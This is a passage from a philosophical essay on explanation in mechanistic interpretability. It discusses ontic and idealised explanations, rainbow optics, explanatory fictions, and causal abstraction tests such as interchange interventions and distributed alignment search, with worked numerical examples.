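Kaplan and Craver's requirement rules out the rays as Heath understood them, since nothing in the eye or the air corresponds to them. If "ray" means the path that light takes, as Ibn al-Haytham proposed, Euclid's lines do correspond to something real, but the causal direction is reversed, because light travels from the object to the eye. So the claim that rays leave the eye explains nothing, but Euclid still explains how apparent size depends on distance.

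### Whether networks contain explanations

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, write a requirement much like Kaplan and Craver's into the definition of the field. They define mechanistic interpretability as the study of explanations that have four properties:

- *Model-level*: the explanation is about the neural network itself, and not about the larger system of prompts, tools and other software around it.
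- *Ontic*: the things it mentions are real. "The aether pushed the bottle, and the bottle pushed the pen off the desk" fails, because there is no aether. Visual rays fail for the same reason.
- *Causal-mechanistic*: it goes from cause to effect step by step, without gaps. "The cube is heavy because it is made of tungsten" mentions only real things but gives no steps.
- *Falsifiable*: some possible result would show that it is wrong.

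Ayonrinde and Jaburi call their version of mechanistic faithfulness *explanatory faithfulness*. An explanation is faithful in this sense to the extent that the intermediate values it predicts at each layer closely match the network's activations over some range of inputs. They assume that the network has an *ur-explanation* for other explanations to be faithful to. The ur-explanation is the ideal account of the network's behaviour in terms of the structures it has learned.

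To show that ur-explanations exist, Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt the philosopher Hilary Putnam's argument for realism about science. Putnam argued that the success of our best theories would be a miracle if they were far from the truth. Ayonrinde and Jaburi reason that because neural networks make accurate predictions about cases that were not in their training data, their internal representations probably correspond to real structure in the world. They likewise reason that if a researcher's explanation predicts the activations at every layer, it probably corresponds to what the network is doing.

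The second use also requires that the activations represent something. The criteria for this follow the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. An activation must carry information about a property, the network must perform worse when researchers remove this information, and patching the information into another run must make the network treat the new input as if it had the property. This condition is sensible because it excludes values that a probe can read but the network never uses.

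Van Fraassen's answer to Putnam is that the success of surviving scientific theories is no surprise, because theories compete and the unsuccessful ones are discarded. This answer suits neural networks even better, because training adjusts their weights to reduce errors. However, selection for success on old data doesn't explain success on new data. To succeed on new data, the network must have learned some regularity that holds in both, and to that extent the first use of the argument is sound.

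But a network can learn a regularity without containing any particular explanation of it. Claude's correct answer to 36+59, for example, is consistent with both carrying and the parallel paths. In astronomy, too, a false theory made accurate predictions. Gardner quotes Bernard of Verdun, a thirteenth-century scholar who argued that Ptolemy's predictions could not have stayed accurate for so long if his principle were false. Ptolemy's theory had the planets travelling on small circles around moving points, which they don't do. The theory worked because those circles reproduce the effect of the earth's motion around the sun, so it captured something real but described it wrongly.

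The second use is stronger because it starts from evidence about the inside of the network, but it still proves less than Ayonrinde and Jaburi want. A list of every multiplication and addition in a run would match the activations perfectly, and they agree that such a list is rarely a good explanation. They also say that the ur-explanation is unique, but the argument doesn't rule out two different accounts that predict the activations equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a model with two equally minimal explanations related by a symmetry of the model, so we can't choose between them by simplicity.

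Few published explanations have met the standard. Ayonrinde and Jaburi name one they think does, an analysis of modular arithmetic in a small network by Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023). They say some others match the model less well layer by layer and noticeably change its performance when researchers substitute them for part of its computation.

Knowing a network's internal steps can also help people decide which mistakes to test for. Kästner and Crook's *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* gives the example of CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match images with text. If someone sticks a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests had not revealed this. Researchers who studied CLIP's internals found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to explain and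 to predict for other labels. Someone who has already seen the labelled apple can predict much the same mistakes from the rule "CLIP reads labels", but knowing about the neurons gives people a reason to try the label in the first place.

### Phenomena inside the network

Van Fraassen's caution is about things that nobody can observe, and it isn't obvious that a network contains any, since anyone with the weights can read or change every activation. Yet Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare features to subatomic particles, as unseen things that researchers must posit to explain what they see. The comparison is fair, because the activation values alone don't establish that a certain pattern of activations is one of the network's working parts.

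Taken literally, van Fraassen's rule makes activations unobservable, because it counts only what people could perceive without instruments, and no one can see the electric charges in a computer chip that way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks that someone who looks at a paramecium through a microscope sees an image and may stay undecided about whether there is a creature behind it. The philosopher Ian Hacking objected with the example of a machine that draws the same grid at smaller and smaller sizes, until only a microscope can show it. He argued that we know what the tiny grid looks like because we made it that way. Van Fraassen answered that this assumes the machine succeeded, which is the point in dispute.

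That answer is much less convincing for activations. Interpretability researchers study numbers rather than the charges in the chip, and those numbers follow from the weights and the input by arithmetic that a person could in principle do on paper. A printed activation is therefore not an image of a hidden object whose existence we could doubt. So the phenomena that a theory of a network has to save can include its internal values and what happens when someone changes them.

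This settles part of the dispute between realists and empiricists. If Claude's story about carrying the 1 describes its computation, some activations should hold the carried 1, and changing them should change the tens digit. If careful experiments found no such activations, a constructive empiricist would have to reject the story just as a realist would, even if it predicted every sum. Ptolemy's theory of the moon had a similar flaw, since it predicted the moon's position correctly but got its size wrong.

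The same reasoning limits how neutral anyone can be about features. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) considers sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a long list. It suggests that a constructive empiricist could use these features for prediction and control without claiming that they are the model's real concepts. This position is consistent, but it doesn't justify leaving open whether the features reproduce the activations or whether changing one has the predicted effect, because researchers can check both.

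Researchers can run a network on any prompt and record every activation, but they cannot do this for all possible prompts. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{47}$ prompts of only ten tokens. Van Fraassen's standard covers everything observable that actually happens, including future events, but people who rely on a network may also want to know what it would do with prompts that nobody ever enters. A claim about all possible prompts therefore has to rest on something besides a list of successful tests.

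A network's activations also don't determine how to group them. Kantamneni and Tegmark explain addition in GPT-J with rotating clock hands, while Nikankin explains it with heuristics, and the activations are the same under both accounts. Further experiments may favour one of them. But if two accounts agreed about every activation and every intervention, no experiment on the network could separate them. Van Fraassen could use either account without believing that its parts are the network's own. A realist would have to argue that both are true at different levels of detail, or find some other reason to believe only one.

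## Whether a model known to be false can explain

Physicists still use rays to explain rainbows, although light is a wave and a ray only approximates it. The philosopher Robert Batterman argues that they have to, because the wave theory cannot explain a rainbow's finer details without using the ray theory. If he is right, some good explanations need a false premise, contrary to Hempel and Oppenheim's requirement that an explanation's premises be true.

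### How rays form a rainbow

In the ray account, sunlight enters a raindrop, reflects once off the back and leaves towards the viewer. The angle at which a ray comes back depends on where it went in. Jagla and Rojo (2025), in *Common principles behind rainbows and boat wakes*, give the formula

$$\theta(z) = 4\arcsin\left(\frac{z}{n}\right) - 2\arcsin z$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle between the sunlight and the returning ray, and $n$ (about 1.33) measures how strongly water bends light. The distance $z$ runs from 0 for a ray aimed at the drop's centre to 1 for a ray that grazes its edge. A central ray comes straight back. As $z$ increases, $\theta$ grows to 28.3 degrees at $z = 0.5$ and 41.7 degrees at 0.8, peaks at 42.5 degrees near 0.86, and then falls to 15 degrees at the edge.

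Near the peak the angle hardly changes, so many rays leave in almost the same direction. Rays that enter between 0.8 and 0.9 come out within one degree of each other, while rays that enter between 0.4 and 0.5 spread over more than five degrees. The crowded rays form a *caustic*, a bright line or surface that each ray in a family just touches. The shimmering lines on the bottom of a swimming pool are also caustics.

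The ray theory puts the rainbow in the right place but gets the brightness wrong. At a small angle $\alpha$ inside the edge of the bow, the predicted brightness is proportional to $1/\sqrt{\alpha}$, which becomes infinite at the edge. The theory also leaves out the supernumerary arcs, faint extra bands that sometimes appear inside the main bow. Physics World's *Deconstructing rainbows* mentions a photograph of a rainbow over the house where Isaac Newton was born. The photograph clearly shows one of these arcs, which Newton's optics could not explain.

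Thomas Young explained the arcs in the early nineteenth century. Two rays leave the drop in each direction, one from either side of the peak, and Young treated them as waves that reinforce or cancel each other depending on how far each has travelled. His theory predicts bright and dark bands, but it puts them slightly in the wrong places and still makes the edge infinitely bright. George Airy corrected both faults by adding up waves from every point on the wavefront leaving the drop. In his theory the bands are roughly $(\lambda/R)^{2/3}$ wide, where $\lambda$ is the wavelength and $R$ the radius of the drop, so a drop a tenth as wide makes the bands about 4.6 times wider.

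### Whether the wave theory needs rays

In *The Devil in the Details* (2002), Batterman wants to explain why rainbows in general have the same pattern of bands, even though no two showers contain the same drops. One could solve the wave equation for each shower, but Batterman (2004) points out in *Response to Belot's "Whose Devil? Which Details?"* that every solution would start from different details, and the whole collection wouldn't show why most of those details make no difference.

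To show that, physicists study what happens to the wave equation as the wavelength becomes tiny compared with the drop. The light then concentrates along lines that leave the drop at particular angles. These lines are the rays of the older theory, and the curve they all touch is that theory's caustic. Squashing the drop a little shifts the caustic but preserves its general shape, so the pattern of bands survives. But the wave equation breaks down when the wavelength reaches zero, because there are no waves of zero wavelength. Batterman concludes that the wave theory is inadequate by itself and that the explanation must use a structure from a theory that physicists have given up.

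Gordon Belot disagrees. In *Whose Devil? Which Details?* (2005), he argues that one can define all the mathematics of rays within the mathematics of waves, and that only the waves need a physical interpretation. A mathematician who had never heard of light could study the wave equation at short wavelengths, derive Airy's result and prove that small changes leave the pattern intact. Someone could then tell her what the intensity of light is, which of her starting conditions describe sunlit drops, and which of her changes correspond to changes in a drop's shape. She would then have an explanation of the rainbow without anyone having mentioned rays.

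Batterman answers that the last step can't avoid rays. Explaining how a change in the drop affects the pattern requires describing the lines of concentrated light that leave the drop and the curve they form, and "now I am speaking the language of geometrical optics," he says. He denies that this makes rays real, and compares them to a shock wave in a gas. Physicists treat the gas as a continuous fluid, which shrinks the shock to an infinitely thin surface. The fluid equations fail at that surface, but no one can understand the flow without it.

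Belot has the better argument about what the explanation implies about the world. At short wavelengths, light waves really do concentrate along certain lines. Someone who calls such a line a "ray" is no longer asserting anything false. Ibn al-Haytham made a similar change when he kept Euclid's lines but dropped the idea that something leaves the eye.

Batterman has a stronger case about what people need in order to understand the rainbow. Saatsi, in *Realism and Explanatory Perspectives*, describes the exact solution for light scattered by a spherical drop, which physicists have had since 1890. For a raindrop it is a sum of several thousand terms, and a computer can add them up without anyone seeing what the spacing of the bands depends on. Later approximations combine waves with rays and make it easy to see how the spacing depends on wavelength and drop size. Saatsi thinks these approximations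 explain better than the exact solution because people can answer more what-if questions with them. But the answers are still correct because of how waves behave.

Saatsi makes the same point about earlier theories. René Descartes calculated the rainbow's angle in 1637 while believing that light travels instantaneously. He still understood how the angle depends on the shape and material of the drops, and could have worked out the angle for glass drops, as Christiaan Huygens did in 1652, getting about 25 degrees.

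### Electron orbits that do not exist

Physicists sometimes use a fiction that is further from the truth. According to quantum mechanics, an electron in an atom doesn't follow a definite path. Measurements of atoms in a strong magnetic field show that their absorption of light rises and falls repeatedly as the energy of the light increases. *Effect of closed classical orbits on quantum spectra* (1987) breaks this pattern down into separate ripples. Each ripple comes from a path that the electron would follow under classical physics, starting and ending near the nucleus. If the electron would take time $T$ to return, the peaks of the ripple are $h/T$ apart in energy, where $h$ is Planck's constant.

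Bokulich (2009), in *Explanatory Fictions*, argues that such orbits explain the spectra, but she doesn't think every useful fiction explains. According to Nguyen's summary of her account in *Do fictions explain?* (2020), the explanation must rely essentially on a model, and the model must show how the phenomenon would change if other things changed. Scientists must also be able to say where the model applies and show that the case falls within those limits. Physicists can do this for the orbits by deriving from quantum mechanics when the orbits will give good answers.

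Schindler (2013), in *Explanatory fictions*, finds a tension between Bokulich's two demands, that the fiction explain independently of the deeper theory and that scientists justify it. If they need quantum mechanics to justify the orbits, the explanation may come from quantum mechanics. Schindler also criticises her for adopting Woodward's what-if questions without his interventions. This gap is serious because, without interventions, her account needs another way to rule out explaining a flagpole's height by its shadow.

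Nguyen's own answer separates two questions, which he illustrates with the tides. Oceanographers explain the monthly change in the tides by the gravitational pull of the sun and moon. According to general relativity, there is no such force, only curved spacetime. But the tides do depend on where the sun and moon are, and the Newtonian model represents that dependence correctly, so it explains why the tides are higher this week than last. It doesn't explain why the tides depend on the sun and moon at all, unless "force" is shorthand for the effect of curved spacetime, in which case the model is no longer a fiction.

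Nguyen's distinction also fits the electron orbits. They show how the spectrum depends on the magnetic field, but interference between waves produces that dependence. Bokulich (2016), in *Fiction As a Vehicle for Truth*, would resist this description. She attributes opposition to explanatory fictions to the view, held by Craver, that explanations are things in the world, such as the causes themselves. She replies that explanations are something people give, and people can use a fiction to convey a truth. This is a good reply to anyone who rejects all fictions, but it leaves Nguyen's second question open, because conveying a true dependence is different from identifying what produces it.

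### Conditions for a useful falsehood

Most falsehoods in science are more modest than inventing orbits that don't exist. An *idealisation* is a deliberate distortion that makes something easier to study, such as the ideal gas law's treatment of molecules as points that don't attract one another. Michael Strevens, whom Bokulich quotes, thinks the false part of such a model only indicates what makes no difference to the result. In *True Enough* (2017), Catherine Elgin calls such models "felicitous falsehoods". She argues that they help people understand real gases because they share the features that matter and the differences are negligible for the purpose. Angela Potochnik goes further in *Idealization and the Aims of Science* (2017), arguing that idealisations can be worth keeping even when they distort something important, because they bring out the one causal pattern, among many, that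 interests the researchers.

These philosophers disagree about why idealisations work, but two conditions cover nearly all their examples. The false model must preserve the dependence in question, and it must do so over a range that includes the case at hand. The ideal gas law meets both conditions when someone asks how the pressure of thin air in a sealed flask changes as the air warms. It fails when someone asks why a gas turns into a liquid, because that depends on the attraction between molecules, which the law leaves out.

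A possible third condition is that people know the model is false. Hans Vaihinger, an early twentieth-century philosopher of fictions, required this. Saatsi doesn't, and Descartes supports his view, since he explained the rainbow's angle without knowing which of his beliefs about light were wrong. But someone who doesn't know where a model is false can't tell when to stop using it. So knowing a model's limits matters more for safely applying it to the next case than for explaining a particular one.

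### Simplified explanations of machine-learning models

Philosophers have brought this debate to machine learning because many of its methods explain a complicated model by building a simpler one. One popular method, LIME, makes many small changes to an input, records how the model responds and fits a linear formula to the results. The formula gives each part of the input a weight, but the model itself may not compute any such weights. The same question applies to transcoders, which researchers train to approximate the layers of a language model.

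The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin objects to such methods in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). If an explanation always agreed with the model, she argues, people could use it instead of the model. If they still need the model, the explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere. She recommends that courts and hospitals use models simple enough to understand directly.

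In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022), Will Fleisher responds to the objection that these methods give mere rationalisations, because the simple model works in a completely different way from the one it is supposed to explain. He answers that idealised models in science also misrepresent their targets and still help people understand them. If a difference in workings ruled out understanding, the ideal gas law couldn't help people understand gases.

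This is a good answer to the claim that an explanation fails simply because it is wrong somewhere, but it doesn't answer an example from Rudin. Suppose a model predicts whether people will be arrested again, using only their age and criminal record, both of which are correlated with race in the data. A simple explanation, that the model predicts arrest for certain people because they are black, could then reproduce most of the predictions. But changing only a person's recorded race would not change the model's prediction. The explanation is wrong about what the predictions depend on, so it fails the first condition, however accurately it reproduces them.

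In *SIDEs: Separating Idealization from Deceptive "Explanations" in xAI* (2024), Emily Sullivan agrees with Fleisher that an explanation shouldn't be rejected just because it is false, but she thinks researchers have to show that each distortion is a successful idealisation. She examined leading methods that score the importance of inputs, and methods that identify what change to an input would have altered the result, and concluded that both fall short. Her position is the most convincing of the three because it puts the burden of proof on whoever offers the simplification. Scientists spent decades finding out where the ideal gas law fails, and few explanations of neural networks have been tested in a similar way.

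### A straight line in place of a curve

A small example shows what stating the limits involves. Suppose a network computes $f(x) = x^2$, and a researcher explains it with a straight line fitted between $x = 1$ and $x = 2$. The line whose largest error on that range is smallest is $g(x) = 3x - 2.125$, and its error is

$$f(x) - g(x) = (x - 1.5)^2 - 0.125$$

The last column of the table gives the network's true slope, meaning how fast its output rises as $x$ increases. The line's slope is always 3.

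| $x$ | Network | Line | Error | True slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 4 | −8.125 | 12.125 | −4 |
| 0 | 0 | −2.125 | 2.125 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 2.375 | −0.125 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.875 | 0.125 | 4 |
| 4 | 16 | 9.875 | 6.125 | 8 |

Inside the fitted range, the line is never off by more than 0.125. At $x = 4$ it is off by about 6, and at $x = -2$ it gets the direction wrong, since raising $x$ there lowers the output. The claim that the network computes $3x - 2.125$ is therefore false, although it is true that the network's output is within 0.125 of $3x - 2.125$ when $x$ is between 1 and 2. A researcher who reports only that $x$ has an importance of 3 leaves readers unable to tell where that number stops applying.

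The limits also depend on the question. At $x = 1$ the line gives nearly the right output, but its slope is 50 percent too high. If the network added a ripple of $0.01\sin(1000x)$, its output would change by at most 0.01, but its slope would change by as much as 10 in either direction. The line would still be useful for predicting the output, but not for predicting the effect of a very small change in $x$.

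The researcher also cannot find the limits just by testing more points. If the slope of a function changes at a rate of at most $M$ over a range of width $w$, some straight line stays within $Mw^2/16$ of the function over that range. Here $M = 2$ and $w = 1$, which gives 0.125. But $M$ has to hold between the tested points too, so the researcher needs to know something about the function besides its values at those points.

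Even with its limits stated, the line answers only the first of Nguyen's two questions. It shows that the output rises with $x$ and roughly how fast, but not how the network computes the output.

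## How a match between a network and an algorithm is defined and tested

*Causal abstraction* is a relation in which an algorithm and a network respond alike to matching interventions. It gives researchers a formal way to make and test claims about the steps between a network's inputs and outputs. A straight line fitted to the outputs, by contrast, does not describe those steps.

To test whether a network matches an algorithm, researchers write the algorithm as a set of variables, with a rule for calculating each variable from earlier ones. In school addition, for example, one variable would be the carried 1. Researchers also need an *alignment map*, a function that maps the network's activations to the variables they stand for. Overwriting those activations in the network then corresponds to overwriting the variable in the algorithm.

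Causal abstraction requires two procedures to give the same result. In one, the researcher changes some activations, lets the network finish its run, and translates the resulting activations into the algorithm's variables. In the other, the researcher translates the change first, makes it in the algorithm, and runs the algorithm. Mathematicians draw this as a square with two routes between opposite corners, and the square "commutes" if both routes end in the same place. In symbols,

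$$\tau\big(M_i(u)\big) = A_{\omega(i)}(u)$$

Here $M_i(u)$ is the network's activations when it runs on input $u$ with intervention $i$, and $A$ is the algorithm. The function $\tau$ translates activations into the algorithm's variables, and $\omega$ translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use this equation to define when any system implements a computation. Like Woodward, they think an explanation should answer what-if questions, and when the equation holds, these questions have the same answers for the network and the algorithm.

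*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that the equation alone doesn't specify where in the network each variable is. Researchers therefore usually also require each variable to have its own set of activations, with no overlap between the sets.

### A network that adds three numbers

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the test with a network that adds three digits, $x$, $y$ and $z$. The hypothesis is that the network computes $x+y$ at a certain location and then adds $z$. To test this, the researcher copies the activations at that location from a run on a donor input into a run on the original input. This is an *interchange intervention*, a form of patching for which the hypothesis predicts the exact output.

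Suppose the original input is (1, 2, 3), which gives 6, and the donor is (4, 5, 6). If the location holds $x+y$, it now contains 9 instead of 3, and the output should be 9 + 3, or 12. But the output would also be 12 if the location held $x+z$, because this donor raises every number by 3. The donor (2, 4, 7) is more informative because it raises the three numbers by different amounts.

| What the location holds | Output with donor (4, 5, 6) | Output with donor (2, 4, 7) |
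|---|---|---|
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |
| $x$ | 9 | 7 |
| $y$ | 9 | 8 |
| $z$ | 9 | 10 |
| $x+y$ | 12 | 9 |
| $x+z$ | 12 | 11 |
| $y+z$ | 12 | 12 |
| $x+y+z$ | 15 | 13 |

With the second donor, any output other than 9 would refute the hypothesis. An output of 11, for example, would suggest that the location holds $x+z$. To confirm the hypothesis completely, the researcher would have to try every combination of original and donor, which is a million runs for 1,000 possible inputs. The location of $z$ needs its own tests.

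In practice, researchers test a sample and report the *interchange intervention accuracy*, or IIA, which is the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm agree:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\big[M(u_k, v_k) = A(u_k, v_k)\big]$$

$M(u_k, v_k)$ is the network's output on the original input $u_k$ after a swap from the donor $v_k$, and $A(u_k, v_k)$ is the algorithm's output after the matching swap. The bracket is 1 if the two outputs are equal and 0 if not.

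IIA can detect a mismatch that comparing outputs misses. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a small network that gives the right answer on all four of its possible inputs. The algorithm has two intermediate variables, and each is tested on 16 pairs of original and donor inputs. The network disagrees with the algorithm on 6 of these 32 swaps, so its IIA is 81.25 percent.

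A high IIA can still mislead. If the location in the adding network held $x$ and $y$ separately, it would pass every test for $x+y$, because transplanting both numbers has the same effect as transplanting their sum. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained the language model GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10. Up to layer 4, they could find $x$, $y$ and $z$ separately, which suggests that the model had not added anything yet. But the hypothesis that it had already computed the full sum scored 100 percent at every layer, because they swapped enough activations to transplant the whole problem.

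The partial sums were more informative. In the middle layers, $x+y$ scored higher than $x+z$ or $y+z$, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and has no access to $z$ when it processes $y$. None of the three scored 100 percent there. Pîslar and colleagues think the model is at different stages of the sum for different inputs, so they use different algorithms for different groups of inputs. Because a single average hides such differences, *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) recommends identifying the inputs on which an algorithm matches the network. This is more useful than an average to anyone applying the explanation to a new input.

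### Learning the alignment map

A variable may be spread over several neurons, in which case swapping only one of them gives the wrong output. Suppose one neuron in the adding network holds $(x+y)+2z$, another holds $(x+y)-2z$, and the output is three quarters of the first plus one quarter of the second. On (1, 2, 3) the neurons hold 9 and −3, and the output is 6. On (2, 4, 7) they hold 20 and −8, and the output is 13. If a researcher copies only the first neuron's value from the second run into the first, the output is 14.25. Copying only the second neuron's value gives 4.75. The algorithm predicts 9, which is $x+y$ from the second run plus $z$ from the first.

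But the average of the two neurons is always $x+y$. If the researcher changes the average from 3 to 6 and keeps the difference at 12, the neurons hold 12 and 0, and the output is 9.

*Distributed alignment search*, introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), looks for such combinations automatically. It rotates the axes that describe a layer's activations, copies one or more of the new coordinates from the donor run, rotates back, and runs the rest of the network. It then compares the output with the algorithm's prediction and adjusts the rotation to reduce the error, keeping the network's weights fixed. The researcher chooses how many coordinates to assign to each variable, although a later version in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns this number too.

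The method found structure that a search over neurons had missed. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a network that looks at two pairs of objects and decides whether both pairs match or both differ. Researchers found no set of neurons that represented "the first pair matches", but they found a representation of it after applying a rotation. The 2023 paper also reports a perfect alignment for whether one word's meaning implies another's. Further analysis showed that this representation split into the identities of the two words, just as an apparent representation of $x+y$ may turn out to store $x$ and $y$ separately.

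### Values that a network holds but does not use

Probes are simpler than interchange interventions because they only read the activations and leave the network's run alone. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, show how far the two methods can disagree. They trained small transformers to find a single digit of a number written in another base. For a number $N$, a base $B$ and a digit position $D$, the answer is

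$$\left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B$$

The brackets mean rounding down, and "mod $B$" means the remainder after dividing by $B$. For 255 in base 16 at position 1, $16^1 = 16$ and $255/16 \approx 15.94$, which rounds down to 15. Dividing 15 by 16 leaves a remainder of 15. The transformers answered 99.83 percent correctly on combinations of number and base that were not in their training data.

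Linear probes could read the formula's intermediate values at the token that gives $D$, capturing all of the variation in $B^D$ and 96 percent of the variation in $N/B^D$. This does not by itself show that the network follows the formula, because probes could also read much of this information from untrained networks with random weights.

Darade and Thorat then patched only what the answer positions read from the $D$ token. If that route carried $N/B^D$, a donor with a different $N$ or $B$ should change the answer, but it never did. A donor with a different $D$ switched the answer to the donor's in 99.84 percent of cases. The route therefore carries the digit position and not the quotient, even though the quotient can be read at the same token. A search for the connections the network needs suggested that $N$, $B$ and $D$ mostly travel separately and meet only at the answer positions.

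The network could still calculate the formula in the last stage, which Darade and Thorat didn't break down. Their result rules out a more specific account, in which the network computes the quotient at the $D$ token and passes it on.

The same gap exists in neuroscience. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, note that researchers can read an object's category from many parts of the human visual system, but only some of those parts predict how people categorise it. They also note that an intervention can show that a part matters without showing what it does. In zebra finches, silencing one brain region disrupts singing at once, but the birds recover after permanent damage to it. Interchange interventions are better at identifying a part's role because researchers using them predict a particular new answer, such as 9, not just that the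 answer will change.

### A match for every algorithm

An interchange intervention tests the network and the alignment map together, and a flexible map can produce the right answers without much help from the network. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if any reversible map is allowed, any network matches any algorithm under five assumptions:

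1. The possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if the list never ends. This is true of texts.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
3. At every layer, for each possible output, some setting of the activations makes the network give that output.
4. The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables a neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron left over in each layer.
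5. The network solves the task, so it gives the same outputs as the algorithm when nobody intervenes.

These assumptions are weak. Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, transformers with random weights almost surely satisfy the second one. The third can fail in theory but seems to hold for language models in practice.

The proof builds the map one layer at a time. Suppose the adding network adds $y$ and $z$ first, but someone wants to show that it computes $x+y$. The map rewrites a layer's activations as a new list of numbers. Since no two inputs produce the same activations, the map can encode the whole input in every number on the list. One of these numbers can then stand for $x+y$, because the input it encodes determines $x+y$.

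After the researcher swaps that number, it contains the code for the donor (4, 5, 6), while the rest of the list contains the code for (1, 2, 3). No ordinary run produces this mixture, so the map can translate it back into any activations that are not already in use. The map translates it into activations that make the network output 12, which exist by the third assumption. There are uncountably many such activations and only countably many mixtures, so each mixture can have its own activations and the map remains reversible.

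The network passes the test, but the answer to 4 + 5 + 3 comes from the map, which is a lookup table of sums. The network only turns a specially chosen set of activations into the output "12".

The theorem proves only that such a map exists, so Sutter, Minder and colleagues also tried to learn one, using reversible neural networks as maps. On the task with two pairs of objects, they reached an IIA of over 80 percent on a network with random weights. A high score is easier to get on this task because it has only two possible answers, but an untrained network has not learned any algorithm for the task.

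The result was even clearer with language models. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", a model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm first works out the order in which the names appear and then picks the right one. A Pythia model with 410 million weights only begins to solve this task after about 3,000 training steps. Yet an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect IIA throughout training, including before the first step, although the untrained model doesn't satisfy the theorem's fifth assumption.

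### Rocks and walls

The philosopher Hilary Putnam raised this problem in 1988, when he argued that every ordinary physical object implements every simple program that has no inputs or outputs. Suppose a program alternates between two states, A, B, A, B. A rock is always changing slightly, so it passes through four physical states in the same time. If we count the first and third as A, and the second and fourth as B, the rock has run the program. John Searle made a similar claim in 1992 about any sufficiently complex object, such as a wall.

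David Chalmers replied in 1996 that an object implements a program only if it would also have followed the program in other circumstances. The labels on the rock describe only one history, not what the rock would have done from a different starting state. Chalmers also required the program's state to have several components, each realised by a separate part of the object, and the parts to affect one another as the program specifies.

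Geiger, Harding and Icard regard the theorem of Sutter, Minder and colleagues as an even stronger version of Putnam's argument, because the match covers every input and every interchange intervention. Chalmers's requirement about other circumstances therefore doesn't exclude such a match, and his requirement about parts may exclude it only if we limit what counts as a part. In the proof, the number that stands for $x+y$ depends on the whole layer and encodes the whole input, so it barely counts as a part of the network. One way to make this objection precise is to restrict the alignment map.

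### Which maps to allow

Most researchers allow only linear maps, such as rotations. A rotation cannot encode an arbitrary lookup table. In the Pythia experiments, linear maps reached near-perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) only once the model was fully trained.

Networks may store some variables in ways that no linear map can separate. Geiger, Harding and Icard mention small networks that store a symbol as a direction and its position in a sequence as the size of the activation along that direction. When they wrote, they knew of no similar case in a large pretrained language model, so it has been a reasonable working assumption that linear maps are enough, but this assumption could still make researchers miss a mechanism.

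Researchers using linear maps can also find mechanisms that aren't there. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows how a map can join two unrelated directions. Suppose one activation $a$ is 1 when a sum needs a carry and −1 when it doesn't, but the network never uses it. Another activation $b$ has nothing to do with carrying and is added to the answer. A map can use $a$ as its first coordinate and $b - 5a$ as its second. If a researcher changes the first coordinate from 1 to −1 and holds the second fixed, $b$ has to fall by 10. The sum 27 + 64 then comes out as 81 instead of 91, as if the researcher had removed a carried 1.

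They found something like this in Llama 3.1 8B. Rotations alone could not align the model with a carry variable, but a rotation followed by a linear map on just two coordinates could. They then removed those two coordinates from the model's activations. Its accuracy on two-digit sums fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent, and removing two random coordinates left it at about 99.1. Other parts of the model may have compensated, so this doesn't prove that the model doesn't use the coordinates. But it is strong evidence that addition doesn't depend on them, whereas the interchange interventions alone would have suggested that Llama carries the 1. Rotations can have the same problem, although the proof for them needs stricter conditions.

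A second proposal is to prefer simple maps and accept a more complex one only if it improves IIA enough, but nobody has a principled way to decide how much is enough. Researchers who use probes had the same argument about complex probes and never settled it. Comparing the results with those from an untrained network would help. For Pythia, one- and two-layer maps scored nearly perfectly only late in training, while the eight-layer map did so from the start. A high score is therefore evidence of what the model has learned only if the same type of map fails on random weights.

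Researchers can also test the map on new inputs. The map in the proof needs an entry for every mixture of inputs, so it may not be learnable from examples. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on different names, IIA was low. The test inputs have to differ in kind from the training inputs, since their maps did well on new sentences with familiar names. Even then, the test won't catch every false match, because the two-coordinate map for carrying also worked on sums that Sutter, Yao and colleagues had held back. Researchers can get additional evidence by removing the coordinates instead of swapping them.

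Geiger, Harding and Icard, two of whom helped develop causal abstraction for neural networks, accept the theorem and keep a minimal definition of implementation that allows any map. In their view, a claim that a network implements an algorithm can be true without explaining much. They think a good explanation should also predict what the network will do on new inputs and after further training, which it can do only if the map uses parts that the network relies on. They cite work in which variables found with linear maps helped predict whether a model would still answer correctly when the task was altered, for example by asking about prices in a different currency.

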